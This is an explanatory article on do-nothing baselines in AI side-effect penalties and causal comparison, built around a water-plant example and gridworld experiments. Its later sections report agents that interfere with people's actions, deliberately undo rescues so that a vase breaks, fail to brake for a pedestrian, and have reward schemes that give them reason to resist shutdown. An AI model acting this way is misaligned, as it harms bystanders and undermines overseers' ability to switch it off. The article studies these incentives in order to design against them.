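# What counts as an AI doing nothing: inaction baselines in alignment research

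## The parts of a do-nothing comparison

An inaction counterfactual is an imagined course of events in which an AI system, or some part of its activity, is absent. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, use it to work out what a system has caused. They compare what happened with the AI to what would have happened without it, and attribute the difference to the AI. The baseline is the "without" side of this comparison, and it can be a state of the world, a way of behaving, or a group of people. But "without the AI" can mean many things, and the answer depends on which meaning the researcher picks.

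Five families of proposals and measurements in AI safety rely on a comparison of this kind:

- Side-effect penalties lower an AI's score according to how far the world has moved from where it would be if the AI had done nothing.
- Counterfactual oracles are question-answering AIs whose designers score an answer only on random occasions when nobody reads it, so that the answer cannot influence the event it forecasts.
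- Research on performative prediction deals with forecasts that change their own outcomes, and so with the gap between what happens after a forecast and what would have happened had nobody issued it.
- Shutdown proposals belong to the work on corrigibility, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as preserving people's ability to intervene even against the agent's current objectives, and they turn on what the AI's objective is worth when the AI is off.
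- Uplift trials measure how much more people can do with an AI system than without it, by setting a group with access beside a control arm that has none.

### Why outcomes alone are not enough

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% survive again. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills, a tenth of all patients, would have lived without treatment, while treatment 1 kills nobody. Survival rates alone don't show this difference, because it depends on what would have happened to the same patients untreated.

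Statisticians write this with two potential outcomes for each person or thing i: Yᵢ(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Yᵢ(0), the outcome without it. The effect on i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, and the other is the counterfactual. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces the notation to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials, and gives the usual name for being unable to observe both outcomes, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Trials estimate the missing outcome from comparable people who went untreated. When an AI runs a whole plant or a whole market, there is often no comparable one without the AI, so the researcher has to estimate the missing outcome from a model.

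Safety researchers also want a baseline because an AI penalized for every change in its surroundings, whoever causes it, can gain by stopping other people's changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a human eating food. The meal is irreversible and has nothing to do with the AI, but an AI penalized for it has a reason to stop the human from eating.

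### States, actions and rewards

Much of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. To explain its terms, suppose an AI controls the chemical dosing at a water plant that supplies 1,000 homes.

The AI is the agent. Its environment is the plant, the river and the town. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, including how muddy the river is, how much disinfectant is in the pipes and which pumps are running. An *action* is what the agent does at one step, such as raising the dose. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward* is a number the designers attach to each step, here perhaps one point for every home with safe water.

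An agent that looked only at the next reward would be short-sighted, so the usual aim is to maximise the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if the agent gets it after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also shrinks the weight of harm that arrives late. At γ = 0.99, contamination that appears 500 steps from now has less than a hundredth of the weight it would have today. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on.

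Researchers represent doing nothing with a special action called the no-op, written ∅. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The default policy is the behaviour that stands in for the AI's own over a longer period. It may be to repeat ∅ forever, or to let a human or an older machine take control.

### The water plant with four baselines

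The numbers in this example are invented. Today, with the AI doing the dosing, 20 of the 1,000 homes get unsafe water. If the AI had stopped producing output, 300 would. With human operators it would be 40, and with the controller the plant used before the AI, 25. Yesterday, 10 homes got unsafe water.

| Baseline | Unsafe homes in the baseline | Effect of the AI (20 unsafe homes) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI falls silent | 300 | 280 homes protected |
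| Human operators do the dosing | 40 | 20 homes protected |
| The older controller does the dosing | 25 | 5 homes protected |
| The plant as it was yesterday | 10 | 10 homes harmed |

Depending on the row, the same AI on the same day protects 280 homes or harms 10. The arithmetic is correct in every row, so the company that sold the AI and a critic of it could both quote true figures. The last row differs from the others because it uses yesterday's plant, which is a past fact, instead of an imagined course of events. If a storm muddied the river overnight, this comparison would count the storm's effects as the AI's. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a simulated world for testing side effects, makes the general point that a starting-state baseline requires no computation but counts everything nature does as a side effect.

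### Five choices

Anyone who makes a do-nothing comparison has to settle five things, whether or not they write them down:

1. What to remove: one action, all actions, an output, the system itself, or users' access to it.
2. When the imagined course of events departs from the actual one, which is the branch point.
3. What fills the gap.
4. Who may react to the absence.
5. How to measure the difference.

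**What to remove.** An idle system differs from an absent one because an agent's presence alone can influence its environment, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. At the water plant, staff who know that an AI is managing the dose may check the gauges less often, even when it changes nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, handle this by giving the world with no agent a separate table of transition probabilities from the one for any action the agent could take. Other researchers leave the system in place and vary only who can use it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, and found that access raised issues resolved per hour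 by 15% on average.

The researcher has to define the removal so that it means only one thing. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists this among the hidden assumptions of the potential-outcomes notation. The treatment must have no other versions, or at least none that matter for the outcome. "The AI falls silent" does not meet this requirement, because the pumps might stop or might hold the last dose they received, and the figure of 300 homes in the table applies to only one of these cases.

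**When the branch begins.** Researchers who study side effects mostly start the branch either just before the AI's latest action or when the AI started. If the AI at the plant goes silent this morning, the town has to manage with whatever skills and equipment it has left. If the town had never bought the AI, it would have kept its operators in practice and might have replaced the old controller by now.

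The evidence on how much people change by working with an AI is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the assistant helped workers learn. If so, a worker who loses it today is better off than one who never had it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without a polyp-detecting AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. After the AI was removed, the share was 36.3%, and the difference from the initial rate was not statistically significant. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

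A Polish study suggests the opposite. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Neither study had a randomised comparison group, and in the Polish one the season or the mix of patients could explain the drop. If the drop is real, though, the table's row for human operators should state when their performance was measured. Operators working without the AI might have left 40 homes with unsafe water before it was introduced, but 60 after years of relying on it (again, invented numbers). The AI would then look twice as useful, protecting 40 homes instead of 20, because it had made the operators worse at working without it.

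**The default policy.** Repeated no-ops are the simplest default policy, but they are not always harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that is driving a car on a highway. Richens and colleagues argue that no single default suits every case, and they make the default part of the question. Suppose a doctor's guidelines call for treatment 1, but the doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. The natural default is treatment 1, and the doctor did harm relative to it. If instead a bystander with no duty to the patient gives nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is no treatment, so the bystander's harm is zero.

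*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme that prices an AI agent's side effects against a safe default action. The contract fixes that default in advance, because otherwise the operator could game the comparison by waiting to see the price and then naming whichever default made it smallest.

**Who may react.** The figure of 300 homes depends on nobody noticing that the AI has gone silent. In a real plant, an alarm would sound, someone would take over the dosing, and the number would fall towards 40, the figure for human operators. So a baseline of pure silence, followed for long enough, tends to become a baseline of human control unless the researcher rules out a human response. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) ran into this problem in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* with a baseline in which the AI never turns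 on, and they concede that its designers would probably just try again.

Reactions also affect the comparison in ordinary trials. Richens and colleagues describe one in which patients who get no treatment receive additional care instead. The difference between the groups is then the treatment's total benefit, which reflects the effect of the extra care. Finding the direct benefit, which most people would want to know, requires correcting for that care. In other trials, the treatment also affects people who don't receive it. *Causal Inference* (2025) gives the standard example of vaccines, where a person's chance of infection depends partly on how many neighbours are vaccinated, so an unvaccinated control group doesn't show what would happen if nobody were vaccinated.

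**How to measure the difference.** The deviation measure, d, is the formula that turns the gap between the actual world and the baseline into a number. In a side-effect penalty, the agent receives its task reward minus β·d, where β sets how heavily deviation counts. Suppose that d at the water plant is the difference in the number of unsafe homes, in either direction. Then d is largest, at 280, when the baseline is the silent plant, the comparison in which the AI does the most good, and smallest, at 5, when the baseline is the older controller. If d counts only changes for the worse, it is 0 for those two baselines and 10 when the baseline is yesterday. The unit also matters. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical works whose AI is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. That AI has reason to choose a process that releases a small mass of toxic waste over one that releases a larger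 mass of oxygen.

A total can also hide who gained and who lost. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and its default equals expected benefit minus expected harm, where harm counts only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default. For the two treatments, with survival worth 1 and death 0, this gives:

- Treatment 1: 0.3 = 0.3 − 0
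- Treatment 2: 0.3 = 0.4 − 0.1

The 280 homes that the AI protects, compared with silence, are also a net figure that could arise in different ways. The 20 homes with unsafe water today might all have had it under silence too, in which case the AI protected 280 homes and harmed none. Or those 20 might all have had safe water under silence, in which case the AI protected 300 homes and harmed 20. The net count is the same either way, so telling the cases apart requires a model of the pipes.

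When the environment is random or chaotic, there is no single world without the AI to compare with. *SafeLife 1.0* therefore compares distributions, using many simulated runs with the agent's actions and many without. For the water plant, "300" would become a spread of figures, low on a dry day and high after a storm. An AI could leave the average unchanged while making the worst days much worse.

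## Three baselines for penalising side effects

At the water plant, the choice of baseline changed a figure that people might quote about the AI. In a side-effect penalty it changes what the AI does, because the comparison becomes part of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes in that state, and r is the task reward. The action leads to the state sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at step t+1. As before, d is the deviation measure and β is its weight.

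The penalty has to discourage needless damage without blocking the task. Suppose an agent has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Walking around it takes slightly longer, so even a modest penalty for breaking the vase makes the detour worthwhile. If the task is to make an omelette, the agent has to break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint.

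They compare three choices for the baseline state:

| Baseline | Symbol | The world on the other side of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Initial inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world as it would be now had the agent taken only no-ops since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world as it would be now had the agent taken a no-op in place of its last action |

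The number in brackets is the branch point, which is step 0 for initial inaction and the previous step, t − 1, for stepwise inaction. The starting-state baseline has no branch point.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They point out that each baseline makes a different assumption about why the agent's surroundings are worth preserving. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. The initial inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way at that point, such as people going about their work, would have kept it in good order. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that people keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, so the latest situation is the one to preserve.

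### Reachability and attainable utility

A baseline gives no penalty until somebody chooses a deviation measure. The simplest one is the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline state. In a world without chance, the reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = γᵣⁿ

where n is the smallest number of steps from x to y, and R is 0 if there is no route. The discount factor γᵣ makes distant states count as less reachable. With γᵣ = 1, which Krakovna and colleagues call the undiscounted case, R is 1 if any route exists, however long. The *unreachability* measure is then 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ).

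Its fault is that it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at every state the world could be in, a set written S with |S| members:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0), summed over all states s in S

The penalty measures how much harder each possible state is to reach from the actual world than from the baseline world, averaged over all states. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

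Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two vases and four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose both vases are whole in the baseline and the agent has broken the first. It can no longer reach the two states in which the first vase is whole, so the undiscounted measure is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both vases, it can no longer reach three of the four states, and the measure rises to 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases. If the first vase would have broken without the agent, the same two states are also unreachable from the baseline, so the penalty for that vase is zero.

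Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the one for its task. These are goals that the agent doesn't pursue but has to stay able to pursue. For each auxiliary reward i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return the agent could collect under that reward if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty and the resulting reward are:

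Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The symbol λ has the same role as β. The first line uses the stepwise baseline, comparing each action with a no-op taken at the same moment. As an invented example, if three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 after a no-op, and 7, 6 and 5 after the action, the penalty is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The scale is 20, so the agent loses a fifth of λ.

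The agent in this example lost a point because the third goal became easier. Relative reachability would not have penalised this gain, because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues count changes in both directions, chiefly so that an agent is still penalised when it gains abilities by avoiding shutdown. Attainable utility becomes relative reachability if it uses one auxiliary reward for reaching each state and counts only losses.

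The auxiliary rewards don't have to be related to what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, 30 per trial by default, and in one test world five were enough to stop the agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. They think this works because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, so an agent that stays able to pursue random goals usually stays able to pursue the ones its designers forgot to mention.

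### Taking sushi from a diner

Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with each deviation measure to separate the faults of one from those of the other. They tested the combinations in gridworlds, which are small grids on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action in each state by trial and error. Each agent played 10,000 episodes, trying random actions less and less often over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 training runs that differ only in their random seeds. They are reported as a score, which the agent never observes, where 1 is the behaviour the designers want and 0 is the behaviour the gridworld is built to expose.

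The Sushi world is a restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. The belt carries a dish towards a diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for getting to a goal square. It can go around the dish or push it off the belt by walking into it, and both routes take the same number of steps.

An agent with no penalty has no reason to prefer either route, and it scored 0.8, leaving the dish alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, the agents using relative reachability and attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the uneaten dish, and this baseline penalises the agent for that loss. The agent avoids the penalty by removing the dish first. With either inaction baseline, agents using the same measures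 scored close to 1, because the diner eats the sushi in the baseline world too.

This is interference, and the agent did worse with the penalty than without one. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever performed best, but tuning could not fix the problem. The two routes are equally long, so even a tiny penalty decides between them.

Unreachability was an exception, producing no interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can never restore the exact starting state in this world. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum, and a constant penalty does not affect behaviour. The measure failed in another world, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner and pushing it to the side are both irreversible, so unreachability penalised both fully under all three baselines, and the agent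 took the shorter path and jammed the box in the corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed that test with every baseline.

A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), formally defines interference. An interference incentive exists if some policy does better than the default policy when the task reward is zero and only the side-effect term remains. This definition shows why the inaction baselines pass the sushi test. In a world without chance, an agent that only takes no-ops is always in the baseline state, so its penalty is zero, the lowest possible. Under the starting-state baseline, however, an agent that does nothing is still penalised whenever the world changes on its own.

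It takes very little to create the incentive. Their smallest example has two states, and doing nothing moves the world from the first to the second for good. The agent can block the move, and its side-effect term rewards it for being able to carry out a future task, which will be to reach one of the two states. Let F(0) be the probability that the task is the first state and F(1) the probability that it is the second. The agent gains by blocking whenever

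F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ = 0.99, a chance of about 1% that the old state will be the goal is enough to make blocking the change worthwhile. Blocking delays the agent by one step if the goal turns out to be the new state, whereas letting the change happen makes the old state permanently unreachable.

The same paper also runs the sushi test on an agent rewarded for staying able to do future tasks. The agent interfered once per episode on average without a baseline, and never when the baseline was a default policy of doing nothing from the start. When the reward was estimated by a neural network rather than calculated exactly, the agent averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it. In the other test worlds, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the baseline made no difference to the number of side effects.

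The accompanying proof that the default policy removes the incentive applies only to deterministic environments. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to knock it over, and should not break the vase itself when the person is going to leave it intact. To distinguish these cases, the baseline has to hold fixed what the person was going to do on that occasion. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

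### Putting the vase back

The initial inaction baseline removes interference but has another fault, which the 2018 experiments show with a second conveyor belt. This belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and then stay put.

With no penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With the initial inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, it scored 0 because it took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised for as long as it stays intact. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such penalties, says that an agent that has already had an impact has an incentive to reverse it as far as possible, whatever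 harm the reversal does.

A calculation with invented penalties shows why the agent benefits from this offsetting. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step that ends with the vase's place or condition different from the baseline. Left alone, the vase would break at step 4. The agent takes it off the belt at step 1. If the agent puts it back at step 2, the vase breaks at step 6.

| What the agent does | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
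|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and stays put | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Takes it off and puts it back | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

Under initial inaction, keeping the vase off the belt makes the world differ from the baseline at all 20 steps. Putting it back limits the difference to five steps, because from step 6 the vase is broken in both worlds. Under stepwise inaction, taking the vase off the belt incurs a 1-point penalty, since a no-op would have left it there. Leaving it off after that is itself a no-op and adds no penalty, but putting it back departs from the no-op again and adds another point.

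In the first column, no penalty size makes the agent prefer to keep the vase safe. At p points per step, keeping it safe earns 50 − 20p and putting it back earns 50 − 5p, so putting it back is better for any p above zero. Once p passes 10, never touching the vase is best. In the second column, rescuing the vase and staying put is the best choice for every p between 0 and 50.

In the experiment, all measures performed well with the stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues combined with inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects. All measures also performed well with the starting-state baseline, but this is weaker evidence for that baseline than it seems, because the vase was whole at the start and the task was to keep it whole.

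The initial inaction baseline did not always lead to offsetting. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting when it counted only losses. Taking the vase off the belt makes no state unreachable, because the agent could still put it back and let it break. The penalty is therefore zero, and the agent has nothing to offset. With discounting, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than in the baseline, which produces a small loss of reachability. Undiscounted unreachability also avoided offsetting. Every version of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted changes in both directions led to offsetting. Discounted attainable utility that counted only losses avoided it some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to training that had probably not converged.

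Across the sushi, vase and box worlds, the initial inaction baseline with undiscounted, loss-only relative reachability did as well as the stepwise baseline with either of the two newer measures. But the undiscounted measure ignores every reversible change, however long reversing it would take.

Designers sometimes want an agent to offset its own actions. For example, an agent going to the shops has to open the front door, and it should close it after leaving. Lindner and colleagues propose that offsetting is desirable when it undoes something the agent did only as a means, like opening the door, and undesirable when it undoes the result the task was meant to achieve, like keeping the vase whole. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline, because initial inaction rewards both kinds of offsetting and stepwise inaction rewards neither.

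Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 using the task reward to draw this line instead. If the agent earns points for every step on which the vase is off the belt, not only for the rescue, it loses later points by breaking the vase. Spread over the 20 steps of the invented example, the 50 points become 2.5 per step. Keeping the vase safe still earns 50 − 20 = 30, but putting it back now earns 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with the finished state. Many tasks have no single finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning points after its work is done has a reason to resist being switched off. The first two objections seem only to limit where the remedy works, since a rescued vase does have a clear finished state.

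### One agent with three baselines

Turner and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time. Their full agent uses attainable utility with the stepwise baseline and plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. Two variants differ from it only in the baseline, so comparing them with the full agent isolates the baseline's effect better than comparing whole methods would.

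Two of their five gridworlds test for offsetting and interference. In Offset, the agent earns 1 point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and fails if it then puts the vase back on the belt. In Interference, it earns 1 point for reaching a goal while a pallet moves towards a person, and fails if it stops the pallet.

| Agent | Difference from the full agent | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
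| AUP | None (stepwise baseline) | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state AUP | Baseline only | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction AUP | Baseline only | Fail | Pass |
| Decrease AUP | Counts only losses | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Learns by trial instead of planning | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction baseline, only losses, states instead of random goals | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | No penalty | Pass | Pass |

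The second and third rows match the sushi and vase results. The sixth row shows how easily the effect of a baseline can be mistaken for a property of the method. Relative reachability failed Offset here, but Turner and colleagues trace the failure to its initial inaction baseline. They expect it would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a measure that counts changes in both directions. The other three worlds in the set test for crates stuck in corners, collisions with a person, and a disabled off-switch.

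The standard agent pushed the crate into the corner and walked into the person, while every penalized agent avoided both. So although the penalty introduces interference and offsetting, the last row alone is not a reason to drop the penalty.

Both sets of experiments are small and early. Krakovna and colleagues call their worlds simplistic and offer the results as a proof of concept. They computed reachability between all pairs of states, which is feasible only when there are few states, and took the outcome of each no-op from a perfect simulator. Each world was also deliberately designed to contain a single temptation. The experiments show that a baseline can create these incentives, and the arithmetic explains why, but they don't measure how often such incentives would affect the behaviour of an agent with many other things to do.

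### Larger worlds

Later experiments give more evidence about the starting-state baseline than about the other two. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley trained agents on boards that follow the rules of the Game of Life, where cells come alive or die depending on their neighbours. Some boards contain spawners, which create new living cells at random. The agents lost points for every cell that differed from its starting value. On boards with spawners, this penalty made the agents disturb the random patterns more, because clearing away new cells brought the board closer to its starting state. In regions that were otherwise empty, they tended to destroy the spawners themselves. The agents interfered as in the sushi example, although these boards were not built around a single test case.

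Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, compared three agents on four SafeLife tasks: an attainable utility agent with the stepwise baseline, an agent with a starting-state penalty, and an agent with no penalty. On the task with spawners, the starting-state agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, while the attainable utility agent earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On the three tasks where the board was static at the start, the starting-state agent had few side effects, and fewer than the attainable utility agent on two of them, but it earned less reward.

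The sushi test would lead us to expect this pattern, in which the starting-state baseline is adequate until the world changes by itself. The pattern is weaker evidence than the ablation, however, because the two penalties also measure deviation differently. One counts changed cells, and the other compares how well the agent could pursue another goal. Turner did not train an agent with the initial inaction baseline on SafeLife, so these experiments do not show whether offsetting appears in a world of that size.

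Lindner and colleagues argue that both inaction baselines work poorly in chaotic environments. Small disturbances grow there, so almost any action, even moving, leads to a very different world from the one a no-op would have produced. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from working at all, while a light one permits serious harm along with the harmless changes. Turner's agents stopped moving when the penalty was large enough, but so did agents with a starting-state penalty in *SafeLife 1.0*, so these results don't show that the choice of baseline was the cause.

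None of the three baselines gives an agent a reason to help. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a gridworld in which an agent can smash a vat to free the person trapped inside. In one level, the vat stands on the shortest path to the agent's goal. An agent with no penalty smashed it as a shortcut and so freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With a stepwise penalty that counted only losses, the rate fell to 0.3%. The person stays trapped after a no-op, so leaving them there incurs no penalty, whereas smashing the vat counts as damage. The same would be true under the other two baselines, since the person was trapped at the start and would have stayed trapped if the agent had never acted. When Tong and colleagues added a separate reward for improving the trapped person's prospects, the rate rose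 to 99.8%. They argued for the stepwise baseline but did not test it against the other two.

Work from 2026 still draws on these penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* restates attainable utility preservation, replacing Turner and colleagues' no-op with a designated baseline action, which somebody has to choose. *LCO* (2026) applies the general form to agents built on language models, with a proxy for the task reward and a penalty for side effects at each step. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as earlier work but instead trains small tool-using agents on examples of actions they must not take. This training doesn't require a do-nothing world, but somebody has to supply the forbidden actions, and relative reachability was meant to avoid the need to list them.

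## Delayed effects and successor agents under the stepwise baseline

The stepwise baseline passed both the sushi test and the vase test, but it misses delayed effects. The comparison restarts from the current state of the world at every step, so nothing the agent did earlier counts against it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is in the air, while in the baseline the agent is still holding it. The difference is small because the vase is intact in both cases. At the next step, the baseline starts with the vase already falling, so the vase eventually breaks in both cases and the agent is not penalized for the breakage. The initial inaction baseline would lead to a penalty, because in that baseline the agent never drops the vase.

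### Inaction rollouts

The usual fix is to compare forecasts from the two states instead of the states themselves. Each forecast is an inaction rollout, the sequence of states that follows if the agent takes only no-ops from then on. One rollout starts from the actual state sₜ and the other from the baseline state s′ₜ. The dropped vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it lets go.

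Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let Vₓ(s) be the value of state s by some standard x, such as how easily the agent could reach a particular other state from it. The *rollout value* is a weighted average of Vₓ along the rollout:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · [Vₓ(s) + γVₓ(s₁) + γ²Vₓ(s₂) + …]

Here s₁ is the state after one no-op, s₂ the state after two, and so on. The penalty then compares RVₓ(s′ₜ) with RVₓ(sₜ).

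Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. Let V be 1 while the agent could still keep the vase whole and 0 once it has broken. In the baseline rollout V is always 1, so the rollout value is 1. In the actual rollout V runs 1, 1, 0, 0, …, so the rollout value is 1 − γ². The penalty is the difference, γ², or 0.98 when γ = 0.99. If the vase broke after 100 steps instead, the penalty would be only 0.37, so the agent receives a smaller penalty for slow harm than for quick harm. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after that step.

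A rollout matters more in the belt example than in the tower example. If nobody can catch a vase dropped from the tower, the agent loses options as soon as it lets go, and a measure such as relative reachability registers the loss at once. A vase on the belt can still be rescued until it breaks, so without a rollout, the measure counts it as recoverable even though the agent may never rescue it.

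### The open door and the red light

Rollouts penalize the agent for delayed harm, but they don't always give it a reason to prevent that harm. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. The wind will knock over a vase inside the house unless the agent shuts the door behind it.

Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points (an invented figure), and ignore discounting and every other difference. In the rollout after the agent opens the door, it stands outside doing nothing and the wind breaks the vase. In the baseline rollout, the door stays shut. The agent therefore receives a 10-point penalty when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once it is outside, the baseline for its next action is a world with an open door and a vase about to break. Walking away leads to the same broken vase, so it adds no further penalty.

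| What the agent does next | Stepwise with rollouts, only losses count | Stepwise with rollouts, all changes count | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 10 | 10 | 10 for every step after the vase breaks |
| Shuts the door | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, shutting the door takes an extra step and doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. If the measure counts changes in both directions, as attainable utility does, shutting the door adds a second penalty, because an intact vase now differs from the default. Raising the penalty weight β never makes the agent shut the door. The agent incurs the first 10 points of penalty by leaving the house at all, so a large enough β just keeps it at home.

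Krakovna has also described a version with a car. The agent earns a reward for driving along a straight road from A to B. It has to accelerate to start, but after that a no-op keeps the car moving at a constant speed. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. With the rollout, the agent receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian at the moment it accelerates. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for running the light and would probably receive one for braking. Under initial inaction, the car is still parked at A and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

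The problem arises partly because the forecast assumes that the agent will never act again. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an agent considers a jump, its rollout assumes it can do nothing about the landing. They suggest rolling out a different policy after the action, such as the one the agent is actually following. An agent whose policy was to shut the door would then incur no penalty for opening it. They leave this to future work.

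### Which effects the agent should undo

Shutting the door and braking after accelerating are both forms of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline rewards neither. This creates a trade-off between penalising delayed harm, which designers always want, and discouraging offsetting, which they want only when it would undo the results of the task. A baseline that treats all offsetting alike can't do both.

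Krakovna proposes the remedy already suggested for the rescued vase, which is to use the initial inaction baseline and give a task reward for every step on which the task stays done. The agent then still gains by shutting the door. The reasoning is that designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but they can be expected to say what the task is.

The three objections that Lindner and colleagues raise seem to differ in strength when applied to these examples. Their objection that the reward could outweigh the penalty for other harm depends on the size of each. In the belt example, the 2.5 points per step that protect the vase would also outweigh a penalty of 1 per step for real damage caused by the rescue. The need for a finished state rules out many jobs, including the water plant, where the agent earns its reward gradually for as long as it runs. The objection about shutdown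 seems the most serious for safety. An agent that earns 50 points evenly over 20 steps loses 25 of them if somebody switches it off halfway, even though it finished the useful work at the first step.

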